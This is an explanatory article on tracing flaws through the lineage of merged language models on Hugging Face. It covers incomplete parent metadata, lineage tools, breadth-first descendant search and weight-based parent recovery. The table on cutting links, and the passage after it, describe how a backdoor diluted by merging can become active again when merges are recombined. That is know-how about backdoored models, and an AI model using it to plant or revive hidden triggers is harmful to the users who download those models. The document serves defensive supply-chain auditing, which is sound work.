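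Renaming does less damage because the card still exists. Even if the site redirects the old address to the new one, software that compares names as text will treat the two names as different models, so it needs a list of former names. It is worse if someone publishes a different model under the old name, because existing links then point to weights that were never in the merge. Specifying the parent's commit in the recipe would expose the mismatch, but the metadata would not, because Goddard's code copies only the name into `base_model`.

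### Descendants that name only the merge

A developer who fine-tunes a merge normally names only that merge as the parent. This is the right practice, because listing every ancestor would make grandparents look like parents. Earlier ancestors can still be found through the merge's own record. If that record is missing, they can't be traced this way from the fine-tune or any of its descendants.

MaziyarPanahi's merge combines Misted-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, using on average about half of each, so SlimOrca's share is roughly 16%. The card names Misted-7B but neither of Misted-7B's parents. The page's family listing also shows no parents, so the structured links have gaps at both merges. The recipes in the two cards fill these gaps, but only for a person or program that reads the text.

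Repairing Misted-7B's metadata would connect both its parents to all three quantized copies. It makes sense to correct the records of frequently reused merges first, because each correction restores the recorded ancestry of every model descended from that merge.

### How one tool looks for parents

Anyone writing software that follows these records has to decide which ones to trust. One such program, the Model Family Tree, draws the ancestors of a chosen model. Its creator, mlabonne, hoped it would help people choose a licence for a merge, so it colours models with permissive licences green, those with noncommercial licences red and those with unknown licences grey.

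The code of *Model Family Tree* looks for a model's parents in four places, in this order:

1. the `base_model` field in the metadata
2. any tags that contain a slash, as model identifiers do
3. a file called `merge.yml`
4. the file `mergekit_config.yml`

The program stops at the first source that gives a result, then repeats the search for each parent it has found. Suppose a recipe lists one parent by its identifier and another by its cache folder. The generated metadata lists only the first parent, so the program stops at the metadata without reading the recipe file, which lists both.

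In *Merge multiple sources of parent models*, a user, XR, suggested reading all four sources and combining the results. Someone replied that the results would probably be redundant and that there was no obvious way to combine them. They are redundant when the card is unedited and all the parents had identifiers, since the card's metadata then comes straight from the recipe. When the records differ, the program could collect the names from all of them, remove duplicates and note the source of each link. This might add some false parents, such as a tag that contains a slash but isn't a model. XR's proposal is still better for tracing flaws, because missing a parent can leave a flawed model unexamined, while adding a false one only leads to an unnecessary test.

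Combining the sources would also require fixing the code. For both recipe files, the program loops over the raw bytes of the downloaded page and looks for a slash in each one. Python gives each byte as a number, so the program never finds a slash, and these last two sources return nothing.

The program also reads the licence before it looks for parents, and a missing licence causes an error that ends the search at that model. The draft cards from Goddard's code have no licence field, so an unedited mergekit card ends the search even if its parent list is complete. In another model's family tree, such a model appears in grey with no parents, just like a model whose card the program could not load. Misted-7B has a licence, but the program would still find no parents in its metadata, because the card's text is not one of the four sources it checks.

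### What a complete recipe leaves out

Even a complete recipe doesn't fully describe how someone made a merge. The main recipe fields in Arcee AI's documentation don't include the mergekit version or the random seed needed to repeat a DARE merge exactly. Merge Crew, a group that shares advice on merging, later added a seed to its example recipe. The recipe also doesn't include options typed on the command line, such as whether to use a graphics card. These gaps make it harder to rebuild a merge, but they don't affect finding its parents.

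A merge recipe can name a parent without specifying its version, and the parent's owner can replace the weights without changing the name. Later changes to the parent don't affect the merged model, so it doesn't have flaws introduced by a later update. It can still have flaws that the owner has since repaired in the parent, even though its recipe now seems to point to a sound model. Upload dates can help establish which version the publisher used, but a signed record of the exact files would be more reliable.

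The recipe also covers only the merge. The publisher of NeuTrixOmniBe-DPO trained the model further after merging it, and a mergekit recipe cannot record the training data or the resulting changes. Even if the recipe file on a model's page is accurate, a later step may have changed the weights published with it.

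## How complete declared parentage is in practice

Most model pages on Hugging Face name no parent. In 2025, when the site hosted over 1.5 million models, Horwitz and colleagues found that fewer than 30% named one. Little seems to have changed since, because only 27% of the 2.56 million models that Wei and colleagues collected appear as a parent or child in the graph they built in February 2026. Both figures cover all kinds of models, not just merges. Nobody seems to have published the share of merges whose declared parents are complete and correct, which would be the most useful figure for tracing a flaw through merges.

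### Empty parent fields

A model trained from scratch has no parent to name, so an empty parent field doesn't always mean that information is missing. Training from scratch is rare among large language models but not among small models in other fields. Stalnaker, in *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face*, counted more than 5,600 models called "ppo-LunarLander-v2". Judging by the name, these are small models trained to land a spacecraft in a simple game, and most probably have no parent. Parent information is therefore missing for less than 70% of the models on the site, but nobody knows how much less.

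The 70% is also easy to confuse with a 60% figure from Horwitz and colleagues, who give it as the share of models without a model card and, in an appendix, as the share of the lineage graph that is unknown. Bin Adil and Aamir cite them for a different claim, that over 60% of models document no parentage.

### Missing cards

The metadata is part of the card's file, so a model without a card normally can't have a declared parent. But a model with a long and careful card may still have an empty parent field, as Misted-7B did. The share of models with a card is therefore a poor estimate of the share with declared parents.

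Published counts of models without cards also disagree. Horwitz and colleagues write in one place that over 50% of models have no card and in another that over 60% have none. Laufer and colleagues, who studied 1.86 million models later in 2025, found cards for 67%, which leaves 33% without one. Horwitz and colleagues cite three earlier papers for the 60% figure when they first give it, so it probably describes an older, smaller version of the site.

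Growth in the number of models can't explain the rest of the difference, because the number without a card would have had to fall while the site grew. Horwitz and colleagues' figures imply 750,000 models without a card (half of 1.5 million), and Laufer and colleagues' imply about 613,000. The number could have fallen if people added cards to old models or deleted undocumented ones, but a difference in counting seems more likely. Laufer and colleagues requested each card separately and counted everything they received, including one card of 11 characters. If Horwitz and colleagues left out nearly empty cards, that would explain part of the gap, but the two papers don't give enough detail to confirm this.

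According to Laufer and colleagues, models with declared relatives nearly always have a card, and missing cards are much more common among models without declared relatives. This is partly because publishers declare the relatives in the card's own file. A parent's card is on average about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derived models have cards labeled as automatically generated.

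Laufer and colleagues found this wording in the cards of fine-tunes and adapters but not in those of merges. But mergekit's drafts may use different words, so people aren't necessarily writing merge cards by hand.

### Declared parents that nobody can find

Some publishers fill in the field with a name that leads nowhere or to the wrong place. Stalnaker looked for such errors in metadata collected in July 2024 for 760,460 models.

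| Problem | Number found |
|---|---|
| Parent named without its owner | 16,477 references |
| No model found for the declared parent | 2,501 references, to as many as 1,371 different models |
| Model that names itself as its parent | 675 models |
| Model that has since changed its name | 596 models |
| Same parent listed more than once | 310 models |

A model name without its owner is often ambiguous. Someone who enters "roberta-base" probably means the well-known model from Facebook AI, but 39 other models had the same name. The models that name themselves as parents create loops, which can't occur in a true lineage because a fixed set of weights can't be its own ancestor. Stalnaker also found nine longer loops, so software that follows declared links needs to stop when it returns to a model it has already visited.

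These errors are few compared with the 274,104 distinct parent-child links in the same data. Stalnaker points out that they can easily go unnoticed, because a model still runs when its card names the wrong parent, whereas ordinary software usually fails if its list of required components is wrong. None of the counts list merges separately. At the time, Stalnaker found no standard way for publishers to record whether they had fine-tuned or quantized a parent, so the metadata was a poor basis for sorting models by how they were made.

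Deletion causes a larger loss. Horwitz and colleagues identified 33,870 source models, meaning models with no parent in the graph, and found that 1,612 (4.8%) no longer existed. The deletion of one of these, Runway's image generator stable-diffusion-v1-5, left 3,038 broken references. That is more than all the unmatched references in Stalnaker's data, so Runway probably deleted the model after July 2024.

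Horwitz and colleagues restored stable-diffusion-v1-5 to their graph by hand, which they could do because so many other model cards listed it as a parent. A deleted merge restored this way would look like a source model, because its own list of parents disappeared with its card. The missing lists also make it hard to tell how many of the 1,612 were merges.

Upload dates are a rough test of the links that remain. Horwitz and colleagues found that the parent had the earlier date in 99.73% of over 400,000 declared relationships. In the other roughly 1,100, the child seems older than its parent. Some of these are probably mistakes, but a publisher who deletes a parent and uploads it again would produce the same pattern.

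### Whether merges have better records

Merges should have better records than fine-tunes, because the usual merging tool lists the parents in the model card and the publisher only has to leave them there. Horwitz and colleagues made the same observation and concluded that the parents of merges are "often known", but they gave no percentage.

*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence of how complete declared parentage is. Of the 317,133 language models studied, more than half had no label for how the developer had derived them, such as fine-tuning or merging. The researchers trained classifiers to predict missing labels from each model's tags and the names of the settings in its configuration file. With the predicted labels, they could follow 131,788 chains of derivation,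 up from 31,795.

With the predicted labels added, fine-tuning became the most common pattern, at 57% of chains, so publishers had substantially under-reported it. This is consistent with merges being labelled more reliably than fine-tunes. But many merges that had looked like single steps turned out to belong to longer chains, so even a correctly labelled merge may have relatives whose labels are missing. Some of the predicted labels will be wrong, and they describe only the type of each link, since the links themselves came from declared parents.

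Merges are common in collections of models with known ancestry. Tamura and colleagues used 143 fine-tuned or merged models in one experiment, and 81 of them were merges. Their larger collection came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which attracted many merges, so the count is little evidence of how well people document them.

A direct comparison is difficult because an undocumented merge usually can't be recognised as a merge, so it isn't counted. One way round this would be to find every repository that contains the file `mergekit_config.yml` and compare the parents listed there with those in the metadata. This would cover only publishers who kept the file, but it would show how often their metadata omits a parent listed in it.

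Merges also have more parent links that can go missing. A fine-tune has one parent, which is either declared or not, but a merge can list three of its four parents and look complete. If each parent had an independent 95% chance of being recorded, 81% of four-parent merges would have a full list. A model made by three rounds of two-parent merging has 14 links, and all of them would be recorded only 49% of the time. Real gaps are probably more clustered than this, because someone who rewrites a model card tends to delete all the parents at once.

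### The leaderboard and the merge tag

In early 2024, publishers also had a reason to hide that a model was a merge. The discussion *Request for separate Leaderboard for Merged Models* began when ajibawa-2023 complained that people were taking fully fine-tuned models, merging them with others and reaching the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Hugging Face's staff didn't want a second leaderboard because some merges were good. They settled on a `merge` tag, which publishers would add in good faith, and an employee began adding it to existing models. One participant suggested requiring every model to state its lineage so that users could trace problems to their origin. Another predicted that a voluntary tag would make no real difference.

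The leaderboard then hid tagged merges by default, so publishers who honestly tagged their merges lost most of their audience. In *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults*, gate369 objected that the site was treating merges like deleted and flagged models. A leaderboard representative replied that the root problem was ancestry, because people were submitting "merges of merges of merges of deleted models" and it was very hard to know what data had gone into them. The representative also said that after a few rounds of merging and fine-tuning, high benchmark scores often did not carry over to actual use.

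Many merges had no tag, so volunteers searched for them. In *Flagging models with incorrect tags*, adamo1139 traced 13 models, and another participant listed more than a dozen others that were dominating the ranking of supposedly pretrained models. osanseviero started a similar list in *BugFix*. It grew to 13 entries, including nine untagged merges or mixtures of experts and three models that no longer existed. Staff corrected the tags by hand.

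The flagging also caught models that were not merges. SUS-Chat-34B was a direct fine-tune of the pretrained model Yi-34B, and its developers had to ask for the flag to be removed. Two of adamo1139's fine-tunes and Mistral AI's official Mixtral Instruct were also wrongly flagged, and at first the leaderboard had no way to remove a flag. Conversely, CoolSpring found in *Incorrect hide filters on some models* that the leaderboard's data wrongly listed two of CoolSpring's merges as not merged and as unavailable on the site.

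Even a correct tag meant only that there was a merge somewhere in the model's history, because the leaderboard's rules also required the tag for fine-tunes of merges and for mixtures of experts that included a merge. Counting tagged models will therefore overestimate the number of merges, and the tag alone doesn't identify any of a model's parents.

Adamo1139 soon noticed that some publishers seemed to be avoiding detection in a new way, by disclosing almost nothing about how their models were made. Adamo1139 cited one publisher whose cards contained only default text and another who declined to answer questions because the method was "proprietary". Neither example proves that the models were merges, and the claim that such secrecy was spreading rests on one volunteer's impression. The Hugging Face representative still took the concern seriously, and wrote that the leaderboard already rejected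 very short cards but that its team had found no good way to require more. The representative added that large developers were setting a poor example by disclosing less themselves.

A later complaint by fblgit, *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard*, described models that avoided the filter because their publishers had submitted them as not merged, even though their cards openly called them merged. Someone tracing a flaw today could still learn from such a card that the model was a merge. If a high-ranking model from this period has an almost empty card, treating its ancestry as unknown is safer than assuming it has no parents.

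### Dependencies outside the lineage graph

A complete list of parents would still leave out many of the models that influenced a merge's ancestors. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) describes ModSleuth, a system built to find such influences. It uses Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to search technical reports, model cards and code to find every model or dataset that a release depended on, then repeats the search for each of those. For four unusually well-documented releases, it found 1,060 dependencies with supporting evidence, in chains of up to eight steps. The releases' own developers didn't know about some of these dependencies.

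Developers had disclosed all of these dependencies, but in scattered documents that few people would read together. Because the total includes only disclosed dependencies, it is a minimum, and it would be lower for a release with poorer documentation. Many of the dependencies are models that generated training data, filtered it or judged outputs. For example, the language model SmolLM3 learned from a mathematics dataset filtered with a classifier that depended on a Llama model.

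A model used in this way is not a parent, because its weights did not go into the new model. ModSleuth would count a merge's parents as direct dependencies, but it would also count a data generator as one, so the total of 1,060 doesn't measure how well developers document merging. The total does show that a flaw such as contaminated training data can spread along routes that a lineage graph omits, even if every parent field is correct.

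Most people don't check even the ancestry that the graph records. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish language models and 95 who use them in software in April and May 2026. Only 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the users traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. Just 5% to 7% of the people invited took part, and they may be more interested in documentation than most. A missing grandparent can therefore go unnoticed for a long time.

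### Checks against the weights

All these figures are based on what publishers wrote, and a page can name parents that had nothing to do with the model. Checking the weights could show whether the named parents are right, but no published study seems to have done this for a large sample of merges. Horwitz and colleagues compared declared links with links predicted from weights, but they treated the declared links as correct to test their predictions.

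Bin Adil and Aamir come closest to checking declared parentage against the models themselves. They estimated the parents' shares in a few merges from samples of the weights and compared the results with the published recipes. For one slerp merge, the estimated changes in the mix from layer to layer correlated with the recipe at 0.999. For a `dare_ties` merge, the estimated shares were within 0.011 of the published values. These recipes were evidently accurate, but the researchers chose merges with public recipes to test their method, so the results don't show how often recipes are wrong in general.

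A proper audit of declared parentage looks feasible. Bin Adil and Aamir's program needs about two minutes and 100 to 300 megabytes of downloads to sample a model with 7 billion weights. At that rate, sampling 1,000 random merges of this size would take about 33 hours and at most 300 gigabytes of downloads. Sampling their parents would add to this, though many merges share the same ones. A sample of 1,000 would give the share of merges with a wrong or missing parent to within about 3 percentage points, provided that the method produced a clear result for nearly all of them.

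## Finding every descendant in a graph with several parents per model

The models that may have inherited a flaw are all those reachable from the flawed model by following arrows from parent to child. A single route of any length is enough to include a model.

A model card lists the model's parents but not its children. Before software can search for descendants, it therefore has to read the parent fields of every model it covers and build an index from each parent to its children. Wei and colleagues read several metadata fields for their graph, starting with the tags, because one field may contain a link that another lacks.

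### The search

Breadth-first search is a standard way to find everything reachable from a starting point. It finds the nearest models first and then works outward:

```
find_descendants(flawed):
    visited = {flawed}
    queue = [flawed]
    while queue is not empty:
        model = take the first item from queue
        for each child of model:
            if child is not in visited:
                add child to visited
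                add child to the end of queue
    return visited, without flawed
```

The queue holds the models whose children the program still has to look up. The visited set holds every model found so far.

To show how this works, we can add two models to the six invented ones from the start. Remix is a merge of Blend and Medic-German, and Blend-4bit is a quantized copy of Blend.

| Model | Parents |
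|---|---|
| Base | none |
| Coder | Base |
| Medic | Base |
| Coder-Chat | Coder |
| Medic-German | Medic |
| Blend (merge) | Coder-Chat, Medic |
| Remix (merge) | Blend, Medic-German |
| Blend-4bit | Blend |

If the flaw is in Medic, the search runs as follows.

| Model taken from the queue | Its children | New finds | Queue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medic | Medic-German, Blend | Medic-German, Blend | Medic-German, Blend |
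| Medic-German | Remix | Remix | Blend, Remix |
| Blend | Remix, Blend-4bit | Blend-4bit | Remix, Blend-4bit |
| Remix | none | none | Blend-4bit |
| Blend-4bit | none | none | empty |

Medic has four descendants. The search reaches Remix twice, but the visited set keeps it from entering the queue again. Without that check, the program would search Remix and everything below it once for each path to Remix.

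The program takes each model from the queue once and checks each link once, so an ordinary computer can easily search even the largest family in Wei and colleagues' graph, which has 299,490 models.

### Shortcuts that miss descendants

Two common simplifications give a shorter list for the same flaw in Medic.

| Method | Finds | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| All parents, all generations | Medic-German, Blend, Remix, Blend-4bit | nothing |
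| Direct children only | Medic-German, Blend | Remix, Blend-4bit |
| Only the first parent of each model | Medic-German | Blend, Remix, Blend-4bit |

Keeping only each model's first parent removes the links from Medic to Blend and from Medic-German to Remix. All three merged or quantized models then seem to descend from Coder alone.

Some research datasets have gaps of this kind. In their study of missing metadata, Ajibode and colleagues kept only the most downloaded parent of each merge. Laufer and colleagues left merges out of their analysis of how similar related models are, so that they could work with a tree. Both choices suited the research, but they make the resulting data unsuitable for a flaw search. Keeping only the most downloaded parent also biases the data, because the lost links all lead to less popular parents. Flaws in obscure models would therefore be the hardest to trace.

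### Why the search should not list every route

A program could also find descendants by listing every route down from the flawed model. This works on a small graph but soon becomes impossible as merges build up.

Suppose a flawed model has two fine-tunes, and every later generation consists of two models that each merge the previous pair. One route leads from the flawed model to each fine-tune, and the number of routes to each model doubles with every later generation because each merge has two parents. A model in generation n therefore has 2ⁿ⁻¹ routes leading to it, which is 524,288 by the twentieth generation. The graph up to that point has only 41 models and 78 links, however, and breadth-first search checks each link once.

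Counting descendants has the same problem. Without a visited set, a program that added up the children in each generation would report 2,046 descendants in the first ten generations, when there are only 20.

Ajibode and colleagues wanted to count routes because they were studying which sequences of fine-tuning, merging and quantization are common. The growth in routes was one of their reasons for keeping only one parent per merge. Someone tracing a flaw needs to find the affected models, not count the routes to them, and so has no reason to drop any parents.

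The program can also calculate contribution shares without listing every route, even though the formula for linear merges adds up one term per route. If it handles every parent before its children, it can calculate each model's share from its parents' shares, with one multiplication per link.

### Wrong, broken and duplicate links

Declared ancestry contains a few loops that can't exist in real ancestry, including models that name themselves as a parent. The visited set keeps the search from following these loops forever. Software can also delete any link from a model to itself, as Ajibode and colleagues did. They found no merge that named only itself, so every merge still had a declared parent after the deletion.

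Longer loops are harder to repair. If A is listed as B's parent and B as A's, at least one of the links is wrong, but you can't tell which from the loop alone. A search from either model will return the other. Upload dates can suggest which link is wrong, but it is safer to keep both and mark them as doubtful until someone has checked. The share calculation has to wait until the loop is resolved, because it must process every parent before its children, which is impossible in a loop.

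Deleted models should stay in the graph as placeholders. Ajibode and colleagues kept a link only if both models were in their collection. On Hugging Face, that rule would discard the 3,038 broken references to Runway's stable-diffusion-v1-5 that Horwitz and colleagues counted, and a flaw disclosed in that model would seem to affect no other models. Software should also keep a list of models' former names and save links as it reads them, since they may later disappear.

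People also download popular models and upload them again unchanged. When Horwitz and colleagues predict missing links from weights, they treat these duplicates as leaves (models without children), which helps them choose between identical candidate parents. This assumption is unsafe when tracing a flaw, because someone who merges a re-uploaded copy will probably name the copy as the parent. It is better to treat identical models as one node and follow the children of every copy. Matching file hashes (short codes computed from a file's contents) reveal exact copies, but not copies saved in another format.

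Quantized copies belong in the results even though 99.41% of them are leaves in Horwitz and colleagues' data. Lower precision is no reason to expect a flaw to disappear, and many people run only the quantized version. Horwitz and colleagues cite the popularity of quantized copies as one reason a model's descendants often have more downloads than the model itself.

The search should also check whether quantized copies have children. If the same percentage applies to the 124,908 copies in Wei and colleagues' graph, about 740 of them have children. Ajibode and colleagues found 236 models in chains that go from quantization to fine-tuning, and 2,016 after predicting the missing labels. The check takes almost no time for a copy that has no children.

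### Three possible answers

If the search finds no route to a model, the model may be unrelated, or its publisher may never have recorded the link. A yes-or-no answer hides this difference, so the search needs three values:

- **Descendant:** at least one recorded route leads from the flawed model to this one.
- **Cannot tell:** no recorded route exists, but this model or one of its ancestors has unknown or incomplete parents.
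- **No known link:** no recorded route exists, and every line of recorded ancestry ends at a model that somebody trained from scratch.

A second breadth-first search can separate the last two. It starts simultaneously from every model with gaps in its records and follows the arrows downward. Every model it reaches, including those it starts from, is a "cannot tell" unless the first search already identified it as a descendant.

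Suppose the flaw is in Coder and the publisher of Coder-Chat left the parent field empty. The first search finds nothing, because Coder is not recorded as a parent of any model. The second search starts at Coder-Chat and reaches Blend, Remix and Blend-4bit, so the answer for these four models is "cannot tell". The answer for Base, Medic and Medic-German is "no known link". A program without the "cannot tell" answer would wrongly clear all four of Coder's descendants.

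An empty parent field can mean that the record is incomplete or that the model, like Base, was pretrained and has no parent. Software needs a separate list of pretrained models to tell the two cases apart, and compiling that list takes some manual work. To build their datasets, Horwitz and colleagues inspected the 800 largest families by hand and filled in missing parent values.

Since most models on the hub have no recorded relatives, "cannot tell" will be a very common answer. Some are easy to rule out. A model whose layers have different dimensions from the flawed model's can't be an ordinary fine-tune or average of it. A model uploaded before the flawed one is also unlikely to descend from it. The date is useless for the oldest models, though, because Hugging Face gives 2 March 2022 as the creation date of everything uploaded before then, according to Laufer and colleagues.

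For the rest, someone has to compare weights, which may also be inconclusive. Bin Adil and Aamir's program returns one of eight verdicts with a probability, and abstains when the evidence is too weak.

Finding no known link between two models also doesn't prove that they are unrelated, because a merge that lists only three of its four parents looks complete. Adhikesaven and colleagues found 409 ancestors (models and datasets) for the language model Olmo 3 Instruct, but only 17 for another release, DR Tulu. The gap partly reflects how much earlier developers had documented.

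### What to report with each descendant

A bare list of names gives users little idea of what to test first. Each result should also include the route from the flawed model, the type of each link, where it was recorded, and the contribution share if it can be calculated from the recipes.

Suppose Blend is a linear average of 60% Coder-Chat and 40% Medic, and Remix is an equal average of Blend and Medic-German. A report on a flaw in Medic could then look like this.

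| Descendant | Affected parents | Type of link | Medic's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medic-German | Medic | fine-tuning | 100% before fine-tuning |
| Blend | Medic | merging | 40% |
| Remix | Medic-German, Blend | merging | 70% |
| Blend-4bit | Blend | quantization | 40% |

Remix is further from Medic than Blend is, but it contains a larger share of Medic, so it makes sense to test Remix before Blend. If each model's row lists its affected parents, a reader can trace every route back to Medic without the routes being written out. In the twenty-generation example, this takes 78 entries, while the last two models alone have more than a million routes.

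If a link's type is missing, the report should keep the link and mark its type as unknown. In Ajibode and colleagues' data, 141,669 links were usable with predicted types, but publishers had declared the type of only 35,101. They also report that Hugging Face's family display leaves out models whose publishers named a parent but no relation. According to Hugging Face's documentation, however, the site infers missing relations, so this inference may not always work.

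Recording each link's sources helps people decide how far to trust it. In Adhikesaven and colleagues' graph, 33% of the links had support from more than one type of source, such as a model card and a technical report, while 7% appeared only in Hugging Face cards. Anyone considering withdrawing a model because of a single-source link should check that link first.

### When a link can be cut

Some flaws can't pass through some links. Cutting those links shortens the list, but the right conditions depend on where the flaw is.

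| Flaw | When to cut the link | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe weight file | the child's own files pass a scan | an adapter still loads the parent's file whenever someone runs it |
| Malicious custom code | the child's repository has none of the code | a configuration file can point to code in the parent's repository |
| Bad chat template | the child has a different, sound template | a later publisher can copy the bad one from the original model |
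| Backdoor or lost safety training | the recipe uses none of the parent's weights | a parent with a coefficient of zero may also be the base |
| Contaminated training data | the recipe uses none of the parent's weights | a good result on one test doesn't show that the model has forgotten the data |
| Licence condition | a lawyer decides that it doesn't apply | a small share proves nothing |

For flaws in the weights, the greatest risk is stopping the search at a model that has passed a test. Zhang and colleagues showed with image classifiers that a backdoor can stop working while still present in the weights. Suppose two people each add the same flawed parent's changes to the same base with a coefficient of 0.3, and both merged models pass testing. A third person then adds the changes from both at full strength. The new model contains the flawed parent's changes at 0.6 of their original size,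 and the backdoor might work again. A clean test therefore clears only the tested model, and the search should continue to its children.

A cut can also be justified if the flaw arrived in an update to the parent and the merge used an earlier version. If the recipe doesn't give the version, the answer is "cannot tell", unless the dates show that the merge came before the update.

Cleared models should stay in the results, with the reason for clearing them, because a disclosure can change. For instance, researchers might first report an unsafe file and later find a backdoor in the same model's weights. Everyone who had cut links because the files were clean would then have to restore those links.

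### How this differs from software packages

Software developers have long had tools for this kind of search. Most programs rely on packages written by other people, which in turn rely on other packages. Tools such as npm audit, for JavaScript, warn developers about vulnerable packages anywhere in the chain. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies the same method to skills, which are add-ons that give AI agents new abilities. A skill is "transitively affected" if a path of dependencies leads from it to a vulnerable skill, and Bhardwaj finds these skills with a breadth-first search over the reversed links.

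Software projects also depend on many packages indirectly. Arafat (2025), in *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, examined 50 popular projects in each of ten package collections. On average, the projects from Maven, the main collection for Java, declared 5.4 packages and pulled in another 74.9 indirectly. The ratio of indirect to direct packages averaged 24.7 for Maven projects and 4.3 for npm projects. Checking only the declared packages of an average Maven project would reveal about 7% of the total.

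A software package remains a separate component with its own name and version, so a developer can replace it with a repaired version and leave the rest of the program alone. Merging mixes the parent's numbers with those of other models, which leaves no separate component to replace, so repairing the parent doesn't change the merge.

Package records are also more complete, because installers depend on them, and Arafat could get full lists from each collection's own tools. For both packages and models, a path in the graph shows only that a descendant may be exposed to a flaw, not that the flaw still works there. A program may never use the faulty part of a package, and a merge may have diluted a backdoor until it no longer works.

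### What existing tools can answer

Hugging Face users can filter for models that list a particular parent, which finds one generation of descendants. The site's documentation doesn't describe a filter for grandchildren, so users have to repeat the search for every result and keep track of the models they have already seen.

A publisher can also set the `new_version` field, which links the model's page to a newer model. A flaw search shouldn't treat this as a parent link, because the developer may have made the newer model without using the older one's weights.

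The *Hugging Face Model Derivatives Explorer*, a public web tool, uses the `base_model` tag to count each model's direct and indirect children, up to 10 iterations. That is deep enough for most families, though Laufer and colleagues found lines of nearly 40 generations. The tool measures popularity, and its description mentions only counts, which wouldn't show which models to test. Mlabonne's Model Family Tree draws individual links, but it shows a model's ancestors, not its descendants.

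Anyone who needs a full list of descendants can download the metadata and search it. Laufer and colleagues' data on 1.86 million models takes up about 500 megabytes without the model cards and about 10 gigabytes with them. Hugging Face returns at most 1,000 models per list, so the download has to go page by page. The smaller download is enough for tracing declared links, but the cards add recipes such as the one for Misted-7B, a model whose parents are missing from the metadata.

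### A 2026 study of flagged models

In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) tried to trace flagged models to their children, starting with 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. The flags cover harmful instructions in weight files, hidden changes to a model's structure and unsafe operations that run when someone uses the model.

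Using `base_model` tags, the researchers found that 136 of the flagged models (0.8%) had children. The 419 children had 22,963 downloads in total, and 100 of these children came from Ultralytics' YOLO11, a model that detects objects in images.

The 419 models seem to be direct children only. The paper calls them fine-tuned models, describes YOLO11's as direct children, and gives no figures for merges, grandchildren or later generations. Its term "fine-tuning chains" could suggest a deeper search than the results show. Nguyen and colleagues consider their exposure measurements a likely lower bound because publishers only partly document reuse.

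The count appears to be incomplete even for direct children. The researchers found 57 flagged models with a flagged parent when they searched upward from child to parent, but only 43 flagged children when they searched downward. Both searches should find the same models, so the downward search apparently missed at least 14. It may have covered only fine-tunes while the upward search included other kinds of link, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

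The 43 flagged children are about 10% of the 419, while the 16,977 flagged models would be only about 1% of the 1.4 million repositories that Protect AI had scanned by April 2025. This gap is consistent with children inheriting problems but doesn't prove it, because developers who start from a model in an old file format often save their own in the same format. For example, only four of one flagged text classifier's 24 fine-tunes had moved to the safer safetensors format, and most of the 24 had never been scanned. Saving a fine-tune normally creates a new weight file, so a child in the old format could contain harmful instructions but hasn't necessarily inherited any.

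A fuller search could start from the same 136 models and follow every type of parent link until it found no new models. It would still cover only models, though Nguyen and colleagues also found references to flagged models in 5,040 code repositories on GitHub and 1,239 web applications on Hugging Face. They note that tools alert developers to vulnerable packages in ordinary software, but nothing comparable warns a developer whose program loads a flagged model. They propose machine-readable vulnerability records that hubs and other tools could pass from a model to its descendants.

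## Recovering undeclared parents from the weights

When a search of declared links ends in "cannot tell", the next step is to examine the weights. They can usually show which pretrained model a merge came from. Identifying the fine-tunes that went into it is harder, and the best method so far works only when given a list of likely parents.

### Why fine-tunes of one base stay close

Pretraining starts from random numbers, so two separately pretrained networks end up with unrelated weights even if they have the same design and similar skills. This is partly because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons, along with all their connections, moves many weights but doesn't change the network's behaviour. Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights and changes them only slightly, so nearly every neuron keeps its place.

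Cosine similarity makes it easy to tell related models from unrelated ones. It is 1 for two lists of numbers that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Bin Adil and Aamir measured 0.998 between Mistral-7B and a quantized copy, and 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. A fine-tune, Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b, scored 0.9998 against its parent, Llama-2-7B.

Scores like these identify the base model but hardly distinguish between its fine-tunes. Their task vectors differ much more. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tunes within 16 families of language models, 176 models in all. The median cosine between the task vectors of two fine-tunes of the same base was 0.0006, so the changes typically point in unrelated directions.

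### Why family trees fail on merges

Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024) introduced MoTHer, an early method for rebuilding model families, in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*. It uses the distance between two models' weights to estimate how closely they are related. In a test family of 21 models, this distance correlated at 0.99 with the number of steps between them. Fine-tuning also tends to reduce the number of extreme weights, which MoTHer uses to infer which of two neighbours came first. An algorithm then picks the links that join all the models with the lowest total penalty, and gives every model except the root exactly one parent.

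That last rule is wrong for merges, and a geometric example shows why. Suppose the parents' task vectors are at right angles to each other and each has length 1.

| Merge | Distance to the base | Distance to the parents | Closest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parents, 50% each | 0.71 | 0.71 and 0.71 | three-way tie |
| Two parents, 70% and 30% | 0.76 | 0.42 and 0.99 | the 70% parent |
| Three parents, a third each | 0.58 | 0.82 each | the base |

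A method that links each model to its closest relative would choose arbitrarily in the first case and miss one parent in the second. In the third, it would record the merge as an ordinary fine-tune of the base and miss all three parents.

Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen ran one small experiment on merges and otherwise left them to future work. They averaged pairs of three separately pretrained vision models, fine-tuned the results, and identified both parents every time. The merged models' cosine similarities with their true parents ranged from 0.19 to 0.98, while those with the third model were close to 0. This worked because the three models were unrelated. In an ordinary merge, every candidate parent comes from the same base, so all the similarities would be close to 1.

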